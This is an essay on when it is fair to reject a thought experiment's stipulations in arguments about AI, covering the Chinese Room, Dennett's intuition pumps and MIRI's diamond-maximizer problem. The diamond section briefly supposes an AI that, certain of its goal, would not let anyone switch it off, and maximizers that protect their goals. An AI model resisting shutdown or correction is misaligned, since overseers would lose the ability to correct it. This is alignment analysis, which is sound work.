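# Fighting the hypothetical in arguments about advanced AI

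## What it means to refuse a stipulation

A thought experiment is a question about what would be true, or what someone ought to do, in a situation that need not exist. The conditions of that situation are called stipulations, and the audience has to treat them as true while considering the question. Someone fights the hypothetical when they answer by denying, changing or evading one of those conditions. Law students and first-year philosophy students do this in class. It is also common in arguments about advanced AI, where the stipulations often go beyond any existing system, for example that a machine is benevolent, obeys every order, or has a goal that its makers know exactly.

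One person might ask whether an AI system that always did what we asked would be safe to put in charge of a hospital. Another might reply that no system would always do what we asked. If the first person is deciding whether to install such a system next year, this is a good reply, because the plan depends on obedience that nobody can supply. But the first person may have wanted to know whether obedience is enough for safety. A perfectly obedient system would carry out a careless order as faithfully as a wise one, and the reply does not address that worry.

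Whether obedience would be enough is a question of principle, about what would be true or right if the stipulations held. Whether to install the system is a question of policy, about what to do now, while it is uncertain whether they hold. "It never would" is a realizability objection, the claim that nobody could bring about a stipulated condition, or know that it held, in the world the argument is about. The strength of this objection depends on which question the speaker meant, and speakers often leave that unclear.

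### Arguing from a case to a principle

The philosopher Michael Huemer gave a plain statement of how an invented case can refute a real theory. He was writing against followers of Ayn Rand's Objectivism, who in his experience dismissed such cases as unreal. In the passage, which Econlib reprinted in 2014, the argument runs as follows:

1. If moral theory T is true, then in situation S it would be right to do A.
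2. In situation S it would be wrong to do A.
3. So T is false.

People are suspicious of the argument because both premises are conditional and the conclusion is not. Huemer answers that the form is a variant of modus tollens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". Neither premise asserts that S has happened or will. He can truly say that he would own more clothes if he lived in Alaska, even though he knows he lives in New Jersey. A theory about how everyone should always act has implications about S whether or not S ever happens, and if one of those implications is false, so is the theory.

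A case from the philosopher Peter Unger illustrates the form. Bob has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti and parked it beyond a railway siding. A train is heading for a trapped child, and Bob could divert it onto the siding but would lose the car. He does nothing, and nearly everyone finds this monstrous. Here T is the belief that morality never requires large sacrifices for strangers. Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, point out that hardly anyone will ever face Bob's choice, but T affects how people budget each month. They compare the case to a randomized drug trial, which looks nothing like a doctor's conversation with a patient but still improves what the doctor knows.

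People use hypotheticals instead of real cases mostly because real cases involve too many other factors. In an example Huemer borrows from David Hume, the paper money in every wallet and safe doubles overnight, and nothing else changes. Nobody is richer, since there is no more capital or labor than before. No historical episode could show this as clearly, because real increases in the money supply also move money from some people to others.

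A defender of T can fairly narrow the theory, provided they admit the change. Hansjörg Walther, commenting on Huemer's passage, noted that someone can restate "p holds in all cases" as "p holds in all cases we can expect to encounter", after which only a realistic counterexample can refute it. But the narrower theory gives no guidance about unfamiliar conditions, and much of the argument about advanced AI concerns conditions that nobody has yet encountered.

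### When the situation is impossible

S need not be actual or likely, but it must be possible. On the standard account of counterfactual conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, "if S were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds that contain S and otherwise most resemble ours. If no possible world contains S, the conditional counts as true by default whatever C is, so every conclusion follows from S.

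That means Huemer's argument fails if S is impossible. Suppose T is true. By the first premise, if S were so, A would be right. By the second, if S were so, A would be wrong. If S is possible, these two statements cannot both be true, so T must be false. If S is impossible, both are true by default, and T can still be true. The argument therefore needs a third premise, that S is possible, which its users seldom state.

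One of Huemer's readers thought the problem was much wider, because in elementary logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is automatically true. That holds for the material conditional, which Huemer expressly said he was not using. On the Stalnaker–Lewis account, a conditional is not automatically true just because its "if" clause is false.

Some philosophers reject the standard account of conditionals with impossible antecedents, on which all such conditionals are true. Daniel Nolan's best-known example concerns Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible. If Hobbes had done it in secret, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. That seems true, and the claim that they would have cared seems false, though the standard account counts both as true. Nolan, and later Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, handle such cases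 by allowing impossible worlds as well as possible ones. Timothy Williamson has defended the standard account against them. If Nolan's side is right, an argument from an impossible S can still have force, but whoever uses it must explain which impossible worlds count as close to ours.

Most of the cases people call impossible do not have this problem. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), distinguished deeply impossible cases, which would break the laws of nature, from technically impossible ones, which are only beyond our present means. A logician would normally count both as possible, so neither leads to the collapse just described. Parfit thought that even deep impossibility does not always disqualify a case. Einstein, for example, learned something by asking what he would see if he could travel alongside a beam of light.

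Kathleen Wilkes argued in *Real People* (1988) that physicists specify the background conditions of their thought experiments, and that philosophers writing about personal identity do not. If people divided like amoebae, for example, we would need to know how often it happened, whether they could foresee or prevent it, and what would become of marriage and debts. Without these details, readers don't know what they are judging, and their reactions are worth little. The objection applies to any story that leaves too much of its world unspecified, even if the story breaks no law of nature.

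Another of Huemer's readers, Daniel Kendrick, made much the same point about a case Huemer uses against egoism. As Kendrick retells it, an egoist with a disintegration ray finds a homeless man blocking his way to work. The stipulations remove every selfish reason for sparing him, including punishment, guilt and any future value in the man's life. Kendrick compared this to imagining our world unchanged except that water freezes at 50 degrees. Much else would have to be different, and he doubted that our verdict on the killing would hold in the resulting world. He also accused Huemer of begging the question, but that charge is weaker, since the argument is about what egoism implies under stated facts.

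### Arguing from a case to a plan

Policy arguments take another form: A would be the best thing to do in S, so we should prepare to do A now. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion can be reckless, because it also depends on how likely S is and how bad it would be to be wrong.

Let p be the probability that S holds, G the gain from preparing if it does, and L the loss from preparing if it does not. Preparing is worthwhile on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, that is, when p exceeds L/(G + L). If a disobedient system in the hospital would do nine times as much harm as an obedient one would do good, the managers need to be more than 90 percent sure that it will obey before they install it. "It never would" is then a claim that p is close to zero, so it belongs in this calculation, but nothing in Huemer's three steps corresponds to p.

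The formula also shows why "that's very unlikely" does not always settle a policy argument. When G is large and L is small, as with fire drills and data backups, a low p is enough to justify the policy.

Writing at Econlib in 2014, the economist Bryan Caplan distinguished hypotheticals that ask you to plan for a contingency from those meant to make a complicated subject clearer. He argued that the odds matter for the first kind, because planning takes about as much effort however unlikely the contingency is, while the benefit shrinks with the odds. It is therefore sensible to shrug when asked where you would buy steak if you only used stores whose names begin with Q. For the second kind, the odds do not matter. One of his examples asks how many foreigners you would have to be able to save before you chose them over one American, which he regards as a clean measure of a person's nationalism.

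A reader named Michael Waldman was unpersuaded. Suppose he thinks all lives are worth roughly the same, but that focusing on saving foreigners works out badly in practice. Then the complications that Caplan strips out as side issues are the whole reason for his view. He has a fair complaint, but declining to answer is a poor way to express it. He would do better to answer that two foreigners are enough, and then refuse to let anyone apply that number to immigration law without further argument.

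In a 1992 textbook, the law professor Jethro Lieberman told students not to quarrel with the hypothetical and just answer the question. He withdrew that advice in *Fight the Hypo* (Lieberman, 2014), which criticizes what he called the FAKE argument, short for "Facts Are Known Exactly". For example, legal ethicists ask whether a defense lawyer may destroy the credibility of a nervous, weak-sighted witness who is telling the truth. The professional code permits it. Lieberman replied that if anyone knew for certain that she was truthful, attacking her could not be moral, and there would be little point in having her testify. Cross-examination exists because nobody in the courtroom has that knowledge. A moral judgment that assumes certainty is therefore a bad guide to making rules for people who lack it.

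Stoner and Swartwood, who defend fanciful cases, agree with him on this point. They call it a gross abuse to treat such a case as a model of a real decision. Their example is the use of the ticking-bomb case to defend torture by actual governments, a use Henry Shue had long criticized.

### The quarrel on LessWrong

Users of LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk, have debated whether it is acceptable to reject a hypothetical's stipulations since 2009. In March of that year, Scott Alexander published an essay there called *The Least Convenient Possible World*. He had asked a friend whether a doctor should kill a healthy traveler if the traveler's organs could save ten dying patients. The friend replied that the organs probably wouldn't be compatible with all ten. Alexander granted that this was correct biology but thought it missed the point completely.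 He proposed considering the least convenient possible world, the version of the case that rules out every easy way to avoid its question. In that version the organs match all ten patients, and the friend still has to decide whether the doctor should kill the traveler.

The essay advised either rejecting the basis of the argument outright or accepting it and naming the fact that keeps it from applying. The second reply carries a commitment, since a person who says he would give most of his money to the poor if corrupt officials did not steal it has a reason to look for a charity they cannot reach. If he does not look, the officials were never his real objection. Similarly, we can ask someone who rejects the hospital plan because no AI is reliably obedient whether they would accept it if one were.

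In 2012 a user called TimS posted *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*. His example came from the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, under which a person kills "knowingly" only if he is aware that death is practically certain to result. Bob burns down a house with Charlie inside, sincerely believing that throwing salt over his shoulder will protect everyone in it. Under this definition, Bob has not knowingly killed Charlie. Students object that no jury would believe Bob. They are right, but their objection doesn't change what "knowingly" means. TimS concluded that fighting the hypothetical amounts to changing the subject. Readers thought he was forbidding this, so he added a correction saying that his thesis was "Notice and Justify changing the subject".

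With that correction, most of the replies are compatible with his position, and several are good justifications. One commenter observed that people construct cases that quietly assume their own side of a dispute, so that anyone who accepts the case loses the argument whatever its merits. Another had been asked whether a society could be good if a few people held all the power and no injustice resulted. He refused to suppose this because he thought concentrated power brings injustice with it. TimS would presumably have told him to say openly that he was now discussing causes. Others objected to stipulated certainty. One had come across a quiz question which stipulated that stabbing a fireman, so that his body would cushion the fall of five children, was the only plan that would work and was sure to work. He doubted that he could ever be even 1 percent confident of that.

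A commenter also criticized Alexander's method, pointing out that every decision procedure fails against a powerful being that checks whether you use that procedure and punishes you if you do. Any view can fail in a sufficiently inconvenient world, so the failure counts against the view only if the world was made inconvenient for some reason other than to defeat it.

Chris Leong returned to the subject in 2018 with *Hypotheticals: The Direct Application Fallacy*. The fallacy is to think that a situation that cannot occur cannot matter, as if a hypothetical were only useful for deciding what to do in that situation. Physics students calculate falls without air resistance because they have to learn the simple problem before the harder one. Extreme cases also show where a rule of thumb fails, which is worth knowing even for someone who never expects to face such a case. Leong suggested replacing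 "this is unrealistic" with a question about how the speaker plans to connect the hypothetical back to reality. The debate continued in August 2022, when a post titled *Please Do Fight the Hypothetical* appeared on the forum.

### Leaving things out and putting things in

People on the forum mostly overlooked a difficulty with the example of falling bodies without air resistance, which is that a case can be unrealistic in two ways. The philosopher Onora O'Neill called these abstraction and idealization. Abstraction leaves out a feature of reality without asserting anything false about it. Idealization adds a feature that reality lacks, such as perfect knowledge. For example, it is an abstraction to describe people as having some limited ability to choose means to their ends, but an idealization to describe them as perfectly rational.

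O'Neill held that all reasoning needs abstraction, but that practical reasoning, which leads to advice about what to do, should avoid idealization. She was more accepting of idealization in theory, where assumptions such as frictionless surfaces can be useful. In the hospital case, a description that leaves out who manufactured the AI is abstract and harmless. "It always does what we ask" is an idealization, so advice based on it applies only to an imaginary hospital.

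Greta Favara, in *Abstraction and Idealization*, accepts that the distinction is logically sound but thinks it nearly useless as a method. She rejects the complaint that leaving something out is the same as denying it, since someone who calls humans x and y has not said that they are nothing else. But any subject has countless true partial descriptions, and being told to use only true ones doesn't help anyone choose among them. A description that omits the manufacturer, for example, may leave out what matters most if the manufacturer has a record of hiding faults. A false description, meanwhile, may be just right for some purposes. Favara would have us ask what the argument is for and then whether its assumptions suit that purpose. This seems correct, and it closely fits the division between principle and policy. Perfect obedience is a suitable assumption for finding out whether obedience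 would be enough, but not for deciding what to install.

### Five grounds for refusing

People who refuse a stipulation may have any of several complaints in mind, and the complaints do not all have the same force.

- The premise is incoherent: Lieberman's criminal law professor supposed Martians who were fluent in English and wholly ignorant of human culture.
- The premise is underdescribed: an AI "does what we ask", and nobody has said who "we" are or what it does when two of us disagree.
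- The premise is unrealizable: a safety plan relies on unfailing obedience, and no one knows how to build a system that has it.
- The premise is unknowable to the agent: a man kills because God has told him to, and has no way of establishing that it was God.
- The premise already assumes the conclusion: "suppose the AI's advice is always right to follow; shouldn't we follow it?"

Incoherence is the most damaging charge against a stipulation, because even an argument of principle needs its scenario to be possible. It is also easy to make too quickly. Lieberman says that nobody could know a language without its cultural underpinnings, but a professor might still describe a Martian who had learned English from a grammar and a dictionary. In *A note on hypotheticals*, posted to LessWrong in 2009, PhilGoetz raised a similar doubt about the infallible predictor in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about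 choosing between boxes whose contents depend on a forecast of your choice. He suggested only that the predictor "may be" a flawed assumption, and charges of incoherence usually deserve about that much confidence.

When a case is underdescribed, it is better to ask for the missing detail before refusing the stipulation, since the speaker can often supply it in one sentence. The objection that a case could never happen can defeat a plan that depends on it without refuting a principle the case is meant to test. An agent's ignorance doesn't count against a claim about which outcome would be best, but it matters a great deal to a claim about what someone should do on the available evidence. This problem arises when a case includes a benevolent AI but no one in the story can verify its benevolence.

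To check whether a stipulation assumes the conclusion, one can ask whether it fixes facts or verdicts. A reader of Huemer's, signing as Alfred Centauri, offered a recipe for refuting any moral theory T: suppose that an act which kills four million innocent people in agony is good according to T, observe that nobody should do it, and conclude that T is false. Another reader correctly answered that this fails against any theory that condemns the killing. Centauri had stipulated what T recommends, whereas Huemer's form of argument lets the arguer stipulate only the circumstances, from which T's recommendation must be worked out. Slanting a case is a milder, related fault. The blog post *On Thought Experiments* objects to cases that add murdered children in order to argue that morality is objective, because the horror makes agreement likelier without making the argument stronger. Daniel Dennett's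 term "intuition pump", for a thought experiment built to produce a strong intuition, covers both sound and slanted cases.

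## The Chinese Room and Dennett's test for intuition pumps

Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 to criticize a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle that became one of the best-known arguments in recent philosophy. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program literally understands language. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

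### A man following rules

Searle's example of strong AI was a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had built to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story never says so, because Schank's group had supplied general information about restaurants. To test whether this was understanding, Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He stipulated the following:

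1. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. The characters are meaningless squiggles to him.
2. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another by their shapes.
3. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call his output answers and the rules a program.
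4. He and the programmers become so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

He also answers questions about stories in English, and to an outside observer the two sets of answers look equally good. Searle thought it obvious that he would understand the English stories and none of the Chinese ones. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that it understands nothing of the stories either. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and that he understood German only partly, but he said the computer's understanding was zero.

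*The Chinese Room Argument*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the reasoning the same form as Huemer's argument. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run it without understanding Chinese. So strong AI is false. The thought experiment supports the second premise only through what readers feel when they picture the man in the room.

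### Five knobs

The journal printed 27 commentaries with Searle's article. In one, *The milk of human intentionality*, Dennett (1980) wrote that intuition pumps were usually good for persuading and teaching, but rarely for discovery, and accused Searle of relying on "ill-gotten gains" from a misleading presentation. He told Brockman (1996), in *Intuition Pumps*, that the term's "first use was derogatory". By 2013 he was protesting that he loved intuition pumps, and that some were excellent and only a few deceptive. The change is smaller than it sounds, since he also wrote in the 1980 commentary that he loved using them and objected to their abuse. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, likewise think critics are wrong to read Dennett as dismissing first-person intuition.

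Dennett got his test for telling good pumps from bad ones from the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, his co-editor on the anthology *The Mind's I* (1981). Hofstadter advised people to treat a thought experiment as a machine with many settings and "turn all the knobs" to see whether the intuition stays the same. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay that collects the relevant passages, lists five knobs that the two editors found on the Chinese Room: what the system is made of, how accurately it computes, how big it is, what sort of being is inside, and how fast that being works. If an intuition disappears when someone changes a supposedly irrelevant detail, that detail may have been producing it.

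Some changes to the thought experiment don't affect the intuition it produces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) objects to Searle's choice of Chinese as the unintelligible language, since Chinese has 1.3 billion native speakers. The objection is fair, but a reader who knows Chinese can substitute Hungarian, and the man in the room will seem just as ignorant.

Speed makes more difference. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) cites Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. A man carrying out one operation per second would need about 32 million years to do what the brain does in one second. Dennett then compares two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other. They compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world, and he thinks we could reasonably call it a mind without calling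 the slow one a mind.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related point in 1990 by imagining a man who waves a magnet, sees no light, and decides that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. He is making such waves, but at a frequency far too low for anyone to see. Steven Pinker thinks Searle has similarly slowed computation until we no longer recognize it as understanding. Tim Maudlin disagrees that slowness matters. The Stanford entry adds that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. This seems right about understanding, even if speed matters to being quick-witted. But it doesn't rescue Searle's intuition, because if speed is irrelevant to understanding, an intuition that depends on the slowness of the man in the room is responding to the wrong thing.

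Size and structure came up because of the most common objection to Searle, the systems reply. According to this reply, the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rules, notes and stored symbols understands Chinese. Searle found it hard to believe that a person who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with some "bits of paper", form something that does. Hofstadter and Dennett thought this was persuasive because of the phrase "bits of paper". In a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Dennett proposed replacing the bits of paper with the Library of Congress and its staff. This makes it much less absurd to suppose that the whole might have abilities the man lacks.

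The rules would also have to be very different from a phrasebook. Someone outside can ask for the product of any two numbers, and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a finite rulebook that always answers correctly must contain procedures for calculating, because no finite list covers every pair of numbers. If the conversation has a limited length, there are only finitely many possible questions, so a list could work in principle. But a list just for multiplying two six-digit numbers would need about 800 billion entries, while the method a schoolchild uses fits on a page. The philosopher David Cole asks what happens if the people outside ask personal questions, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers in Chinese would express memories and opinions that Searle doesn't share and cannot read, and they would not be about him. Cole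 infers that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is somebody other than Searle, so Searle's failure to understand it doesn't prove that nobody there does.

The last knob is who or what carries out the program. Margaret Boden pointed out that a computer's processor is not conscious, whereas Searle put a conscious man in its place and asked us to see things from his position. If a mindless device manipulates the symbols, nobody is in the room to report that he doesn't understand. Searle turned this knob himself. In answer to the systems reply, he had the man memorize all the rules and symbols and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and still found no understanding. When others proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron, he imagined a man opening and closing water valves in the same pattern. Most people feel sure that water pipes don't understand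 Chinese, so this version strengthens his intuition, but the intuition no longer rests on what the man can report about himself.

### Failing to imagine what was stipulated

Dennett's main objection is that readers never imagine the case Searle described. Searle asks them to suppose a program good enough to hold any conversation with a native speaker, but they picture a man leafing through a manual. They see that the manual doesn't understand Chinese and conclude that the program doesn't either. In 2013 Dennett wrote that the room "persuades by clouding our imagination". He accepts Searle's stipulations and complains that Searle's sympathizers lose track of them, which is the opposite of fighting the hypothetical. Psychologists have since measured failures of this kind in other thought experiments.

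In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, Robert Damper blames the thought experiment more than its readers. He borrows the philosopher Roy Sorensen's term "undersupposing" for a thought experiment that leaves too much for the audience to fill in. Searle doesn't explain how the program stores knowledge of the world, or how it would handle a request to repeat the question before last. Readers therefore imagine different programs and argue about different rooms. Damper also doubts that anyone can say what it would be like to be the man who has memorized everything. Searle's defenders answer that whether a human could memorize it all is irrelevant in principle. That answers the objection that the feat is impossible, but not Damper's better objection that Searle claims to know how it would feel to do it.

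Dennett doesn't always insist on taking a thought experiment as stipulated. Asked to suppose that a cow gave birth to something atom-for-atom identical to a shark, he declines to discuss whether it would be a shark. His rule of thumb is that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. He could have dismissed the Chinese Room by that rule, since its clerk would take millions of years over a second's thought. He took the stronger course of accepting the clerk as described and asking what followed.

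### Searle's reply

Searle and Dennett argued about this in The New York Review of Books for more than a decade. The 1982 exchange began with Searle's protest that Hofstadter and Dennett had misquoted him as writing "a few slips of paper", when he had always meant a very large number of bits. Dennett apologized and said that his case did not depend on the error. He later added that if such a small change did determine whether the argument worked, that was just the kind of sensitivity that turning the knobs was meant to expose.

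Searle denied that he was reasoning from the parts to the whole. He agreed that wholes can have properties their parts lack, such as the liquidity of water. He objected that neither the man nor the system, even one as large as the Library of Congress, has any way to attach meaning to the symbols. Both have syntax (rules for arranging symbols by shape) but no semantics (what the symbols are about). A larger program only adds more syntax, so its size is irrelevant. He also did not accept that identical behavior shows identical minds, since a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed while working on different principles.

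Searle also stated the argument without the room. He argued that programs are purely formal, minds have meaningful contents, and syntax is not sufficient for semantics, so no program is sufficient by itself for a mind. Dennett rejected all three premises. He wrote that a program on a shelf cannot even add two and two, but a running program is a physical process with effects in the world. David Chalmers made a similar point with a parody in which recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Dennett also held that no mind has the kind of intrinsic meaning Searle meant, and that Searle's real subject was consciousness. Searle answered in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that the man in the room does not understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously. He accused Dennett of assuming the claim in dispute,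 that whatever behaves as if it had a mind has one.

Whether size matters depends on how the argument uses the room. If the room only illustrates the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, changing its details cannot damage the argument, but it gives someone who denies the premise, as Dennett does, no reason to accept it. If the room is the evidence for the premise, that evidence consists of readers' reactions, and Dennett is entitled to ask what they were reacting to. Searle used the room in both ways, at one point calling it a parable that reminds us of an obvious truth.

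The critics have shown that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't prove that the whole system fails to understand it. As the philosopher Jack Copeland put it, a clerk may have no taxable assets in Japan while the organization he belongs to has plenty. But this is no reason to think that the system does understand, and Searle was right that many defenders of the systems reply simply assumed so. Dennett's considered claim was only that the thought experiment fails to prove that strong AI is impossible, and he left open whether any actual program understood anything.

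### Once the program existed

Language models now converse fluently in Chinese, so readers no longer have to imagine the behavior that Searle stipulated. In 2001 Damper dismissed the argument partly on the grounds that a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker was so remote as to be science fiction. This objection was always weak because the argument concerns a question of principle, and it has since lost its factual basis.

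A language model works differently from Searle's room, because nobody wrote the rules by which it answers. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) lists four ways in which these models differ from classical symbol processing: they encode information as continuous values, compress statistical patterns that go well beyond grammar, work by operations such as matrix multiplication, and learn by association. The Churchlands and the philosopher Andy Clark had thought such differences important. They agreed with Searle that a program like Schank's understands nothing, but attributed this to the kind of computation it used.

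Searle meant his argument to cover any formal principles, and a man could in theory do a network's arithmetic with a pencil. If the network has 100 billion weights and uses each one in one multiplication for every fragment of a word, then at one multiplication per second he would finish a fragment in a little over 3,000 years. This version partly answers Damper's complaint, because we can now say what the man would be doing. Readers are also much less likely to picture a man with a phrasebook, but the man doing the arithmetic would still not learn any Chinese from it.

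Philosophers still disagree about what follows from the Chinese Room. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the field as deeply divided, and presents the sceptical case through Searle and Stevan Harnad's symbol-grounding problem. Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. He argued that symbols must at some point connect with something outside language, such as perception and action. His argument raises Searle's worry about meaning but doesn't rely on the point of view of the man in the room, so changing the details of the thought experiment, as Dennett's test does, doesn't affect it.

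The Stanford entry leans toward the opposite view. It says that if a model diagnoses, argues and teaches better than professionals do, insisting that it understands nothing is "sad sour grapes". "Real" understanding would then be undetectable and would make no difference to how anyone uses language. The entry also reports that in 2024 ChatGPT stated that it understood English and, a few minutes later, agreed with Searle that it didn't. These answers are poor evidence for either side, because a model's statements about itself depend heavily on its training.

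*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) considers an extreme change in internal structure. For any fixed language model, there could be a lookup table, a list of inputs and outputs, that gives identical responses. The paper assumes that such a table is not conscious, and concludes that any theory that attributes consciousness to the model because of its behavior must also attribute it to the table. The same substitution can be applied to understanding. Someone who thinks the model understands but the table doesn't has conceded to Searle that behavior isn't enough, but can still agree with Dennett that the right internal organization would be.

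### Which setting to believe

Enlarging the room, as Dennett advises, has led people to opposite conclusions. Ray Kurzweil imagined a hundred trillion people simulating the brain of a Chinese speaker, and thought it would certainly be correct to say that such a system knows Chinese. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagined the inhabitants of India doing the processing, and found it very implausible that there was any understanding beyond that of the individuals.

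Hofstadter and Dennett never claimed that turning the knobs would settle such a disagreement. If changing a detail changes our intuition, that detail affects our judgment, but in the passages from *The Mind's I* they leave the question of which version to trust to careful examination. In the Churchlands' example, we can say that the man with the magnet is wrong because Maxwell's theory predicts visible light at higher frequencies and instruments confirm it. Searle's supporters and critics have no comparable theory of understanding that both sides accept.

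## The diamond maximizer: a known goal and unlimited computing power

In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed a problem on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. The task in *Diamond maximizer* is to describe a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible if someone ran it on a finite computer far too large to build. People at MIRI cared about the problem because they thought that anyone who could write the program would have learned how to direct an AI toward a goal.

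### What the stipulations remove and what they leave

Yudkowsky chose diamond because physics can define it. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and it counts as diamond while it shares electron bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility function gives each possible history of the universe, h, the score

U(h) = τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + …

where τ₁ is the time that the first carbon atom spends bonded in this way, τ₂ the time for the second, and so on. A million atoms bonded for two years therefore score the same as two million bonded for one.

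The definition is looser than a jeweler's because it also counts lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon with a different crystal structure. Yudkowsky would accept any precise definition as long as at least some people would call the highest-scoring result diamond. But the page gave the wrong number of bonds until a reader asked "Shouldn't this be four?" and someone fixed it. If the definition had required three bonds, the program would have made graphite.

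A goal this simple avoids the difficulty of specifying human values, which are so varied that any written list will leave something out. An AI that maximized the list might produce an outcome its designers had never considered and would hate. With unlimited computing power, a solution can't fail by being too slow.

The hardest remaining problem is connecting the goal to the program's own model of the world. The definition refers to protons and electrons, but the program has to work out physics for itself, and its best theory might contain fields but no particles. The program would then need a rule for identifying which patterns in the fields are carbon atoms, and the programmer has to supply that rule without knowing what theory the program will arrive at.

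The computer is also part of the world it acts on. The program must take into account that dropping an anvil on its hardware would end its diamond production. Standard models of an ideal agent leave this out because they place the agent outside its environment. The program may rewrite itself or build other agents, and it needs some reason to expect that the new version or the other agents will pursue diamond too. If it is certain of its goal, it may have no reason to let anyone switch it off. It may meet agents that can predict its choices, as in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky described an easier version, which he still considered unsolved, in which the computer sits outside the world and no other agent predicts its choices. The main difficulty left is then probably connecting the goal to the program's model of the world.

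### Why suppose a computer that nobody could build?

Any program that works on an ordinary computer also works on an enormous one, which can run it step by step. So if we can't write a program that solves a problem on the enormous computer, we can't write one for an ordinary computer either.

Chess shows how a solution nobody can run may still be useful. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly. It follows every legal move, every legal reply and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The search is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backwards to the opening position, assuming at each step that the player to move picks the best result available, and so finds the best first move. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90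 years to find that move.

Shannon went on to discuss programs that people could actually run, which looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions they reached, for example by counting the pieces left. It took another 47 years, and several new ideas, such as a way to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice, before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Shannon knew from the start what the practical programs were approximating, unlike Edgar Allan Poe, who had argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess. MIRI's researchers thought that alignment was still where chess had been in Poe's time, because nobody could write down a program for a good AI even with unlimited computing power.

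"No such computer exists" is therefore a poor answer to the diamond problem. The enormous computer is there to make the problem easier, so removing it makes the problem harder. Anyone who raises the objection would have to show that limits on computing make the problem easier.

A different task is to write a program that makes a fair amount of diamond on a modest computer, with people watching. This would not solve Yudkowsky's problem, but it may be all that anyone needs. The program may also be easier to direct at the intended goal, because a weak system is less able to find strange ways of scoring well. Failing to solve the problem with unlimited computing power therefore doesn't show that we can't build a useful limited system.

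### Two ways to cheat

Advocates of this method at MIRI also noted that it fails when a premise removes the difficulty under study. Suppose we want to know how an agent could trust a successor to keep its goals. If the agent can simulate the successor exactly, it can check everything the successor would do. But an agent must be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so this only works for weaker successors and doesn't show how to trust a stronger one. The advocates proposed turning whatever the easy solution left out into a requirement for the next attempt. Here, the agent would have to approve its successor by general reasoning, without predicting each action.

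A premise can also hide the difficulty in an undefined term. An early programmer might believe that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest ideal goodness. He could write the code that displays the board and accepts moves, using random numbers as a placeholder for goodness, but he would eventually find that he had no idea how to calculate it. In a theoretical paper, a Greek letter can hide this gap for much longer because the paper doesn't have to work as a program.

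These warnings suggest two questions to ask about any argument that starts by supposing an AI has utility function U. The first is whether someone could calculate U, given unlimited time and a description of the world in the AI's own terms. The second is whether the argument is about how an AI comes to have U or keeps it. If it is, supposing that the AI has U assumes the answer.

The diamond maximizer fails the first question, but openly, because Yudkowsky wanted people to work on the missing calculation. "Suppose the AI maximizes human flourishing" can fail it without anyone noticing, because "flourishing" may be no better defined than "ideal goodness". The first question doesn't apply to an argument that holds whatever U is, such as one claiming that nearly any maximizer would protect its goal. The second question still applies, because supposing a maximizer doesn't show that training produces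 them.

### Training an AI to like diamonds

Engineers now mostly train AI systems instead of writing down goals for them, and a trained system may not maximize any fixed utility function. If it doesn't, results about maximizers may not apply to it. This objection is more serious than the one about unlimited computing power, because it concerns the kind of system people are building.

Alex Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, called pure diamond maximizers "anti-natural" and wanted instead to train an AI that makes a great deal of diamond, though not necessarily as much as possible. Even an AI that killed everyone would be acceptable, since he was only testing whether training can instill a chosen goal. He relied on shard theory, which holds that training gives a system many separate motivations, or shards, each active in certain situations.

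In Turner's story, the AI first learns about the world from a large body of data and from human demonstrations. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, other shiny objects and chairs. They set it harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, with a diamond at the end of each. Turner expects the AI's learned concept of diamond to come to guide its decisions, so nobody has to define "diamond".

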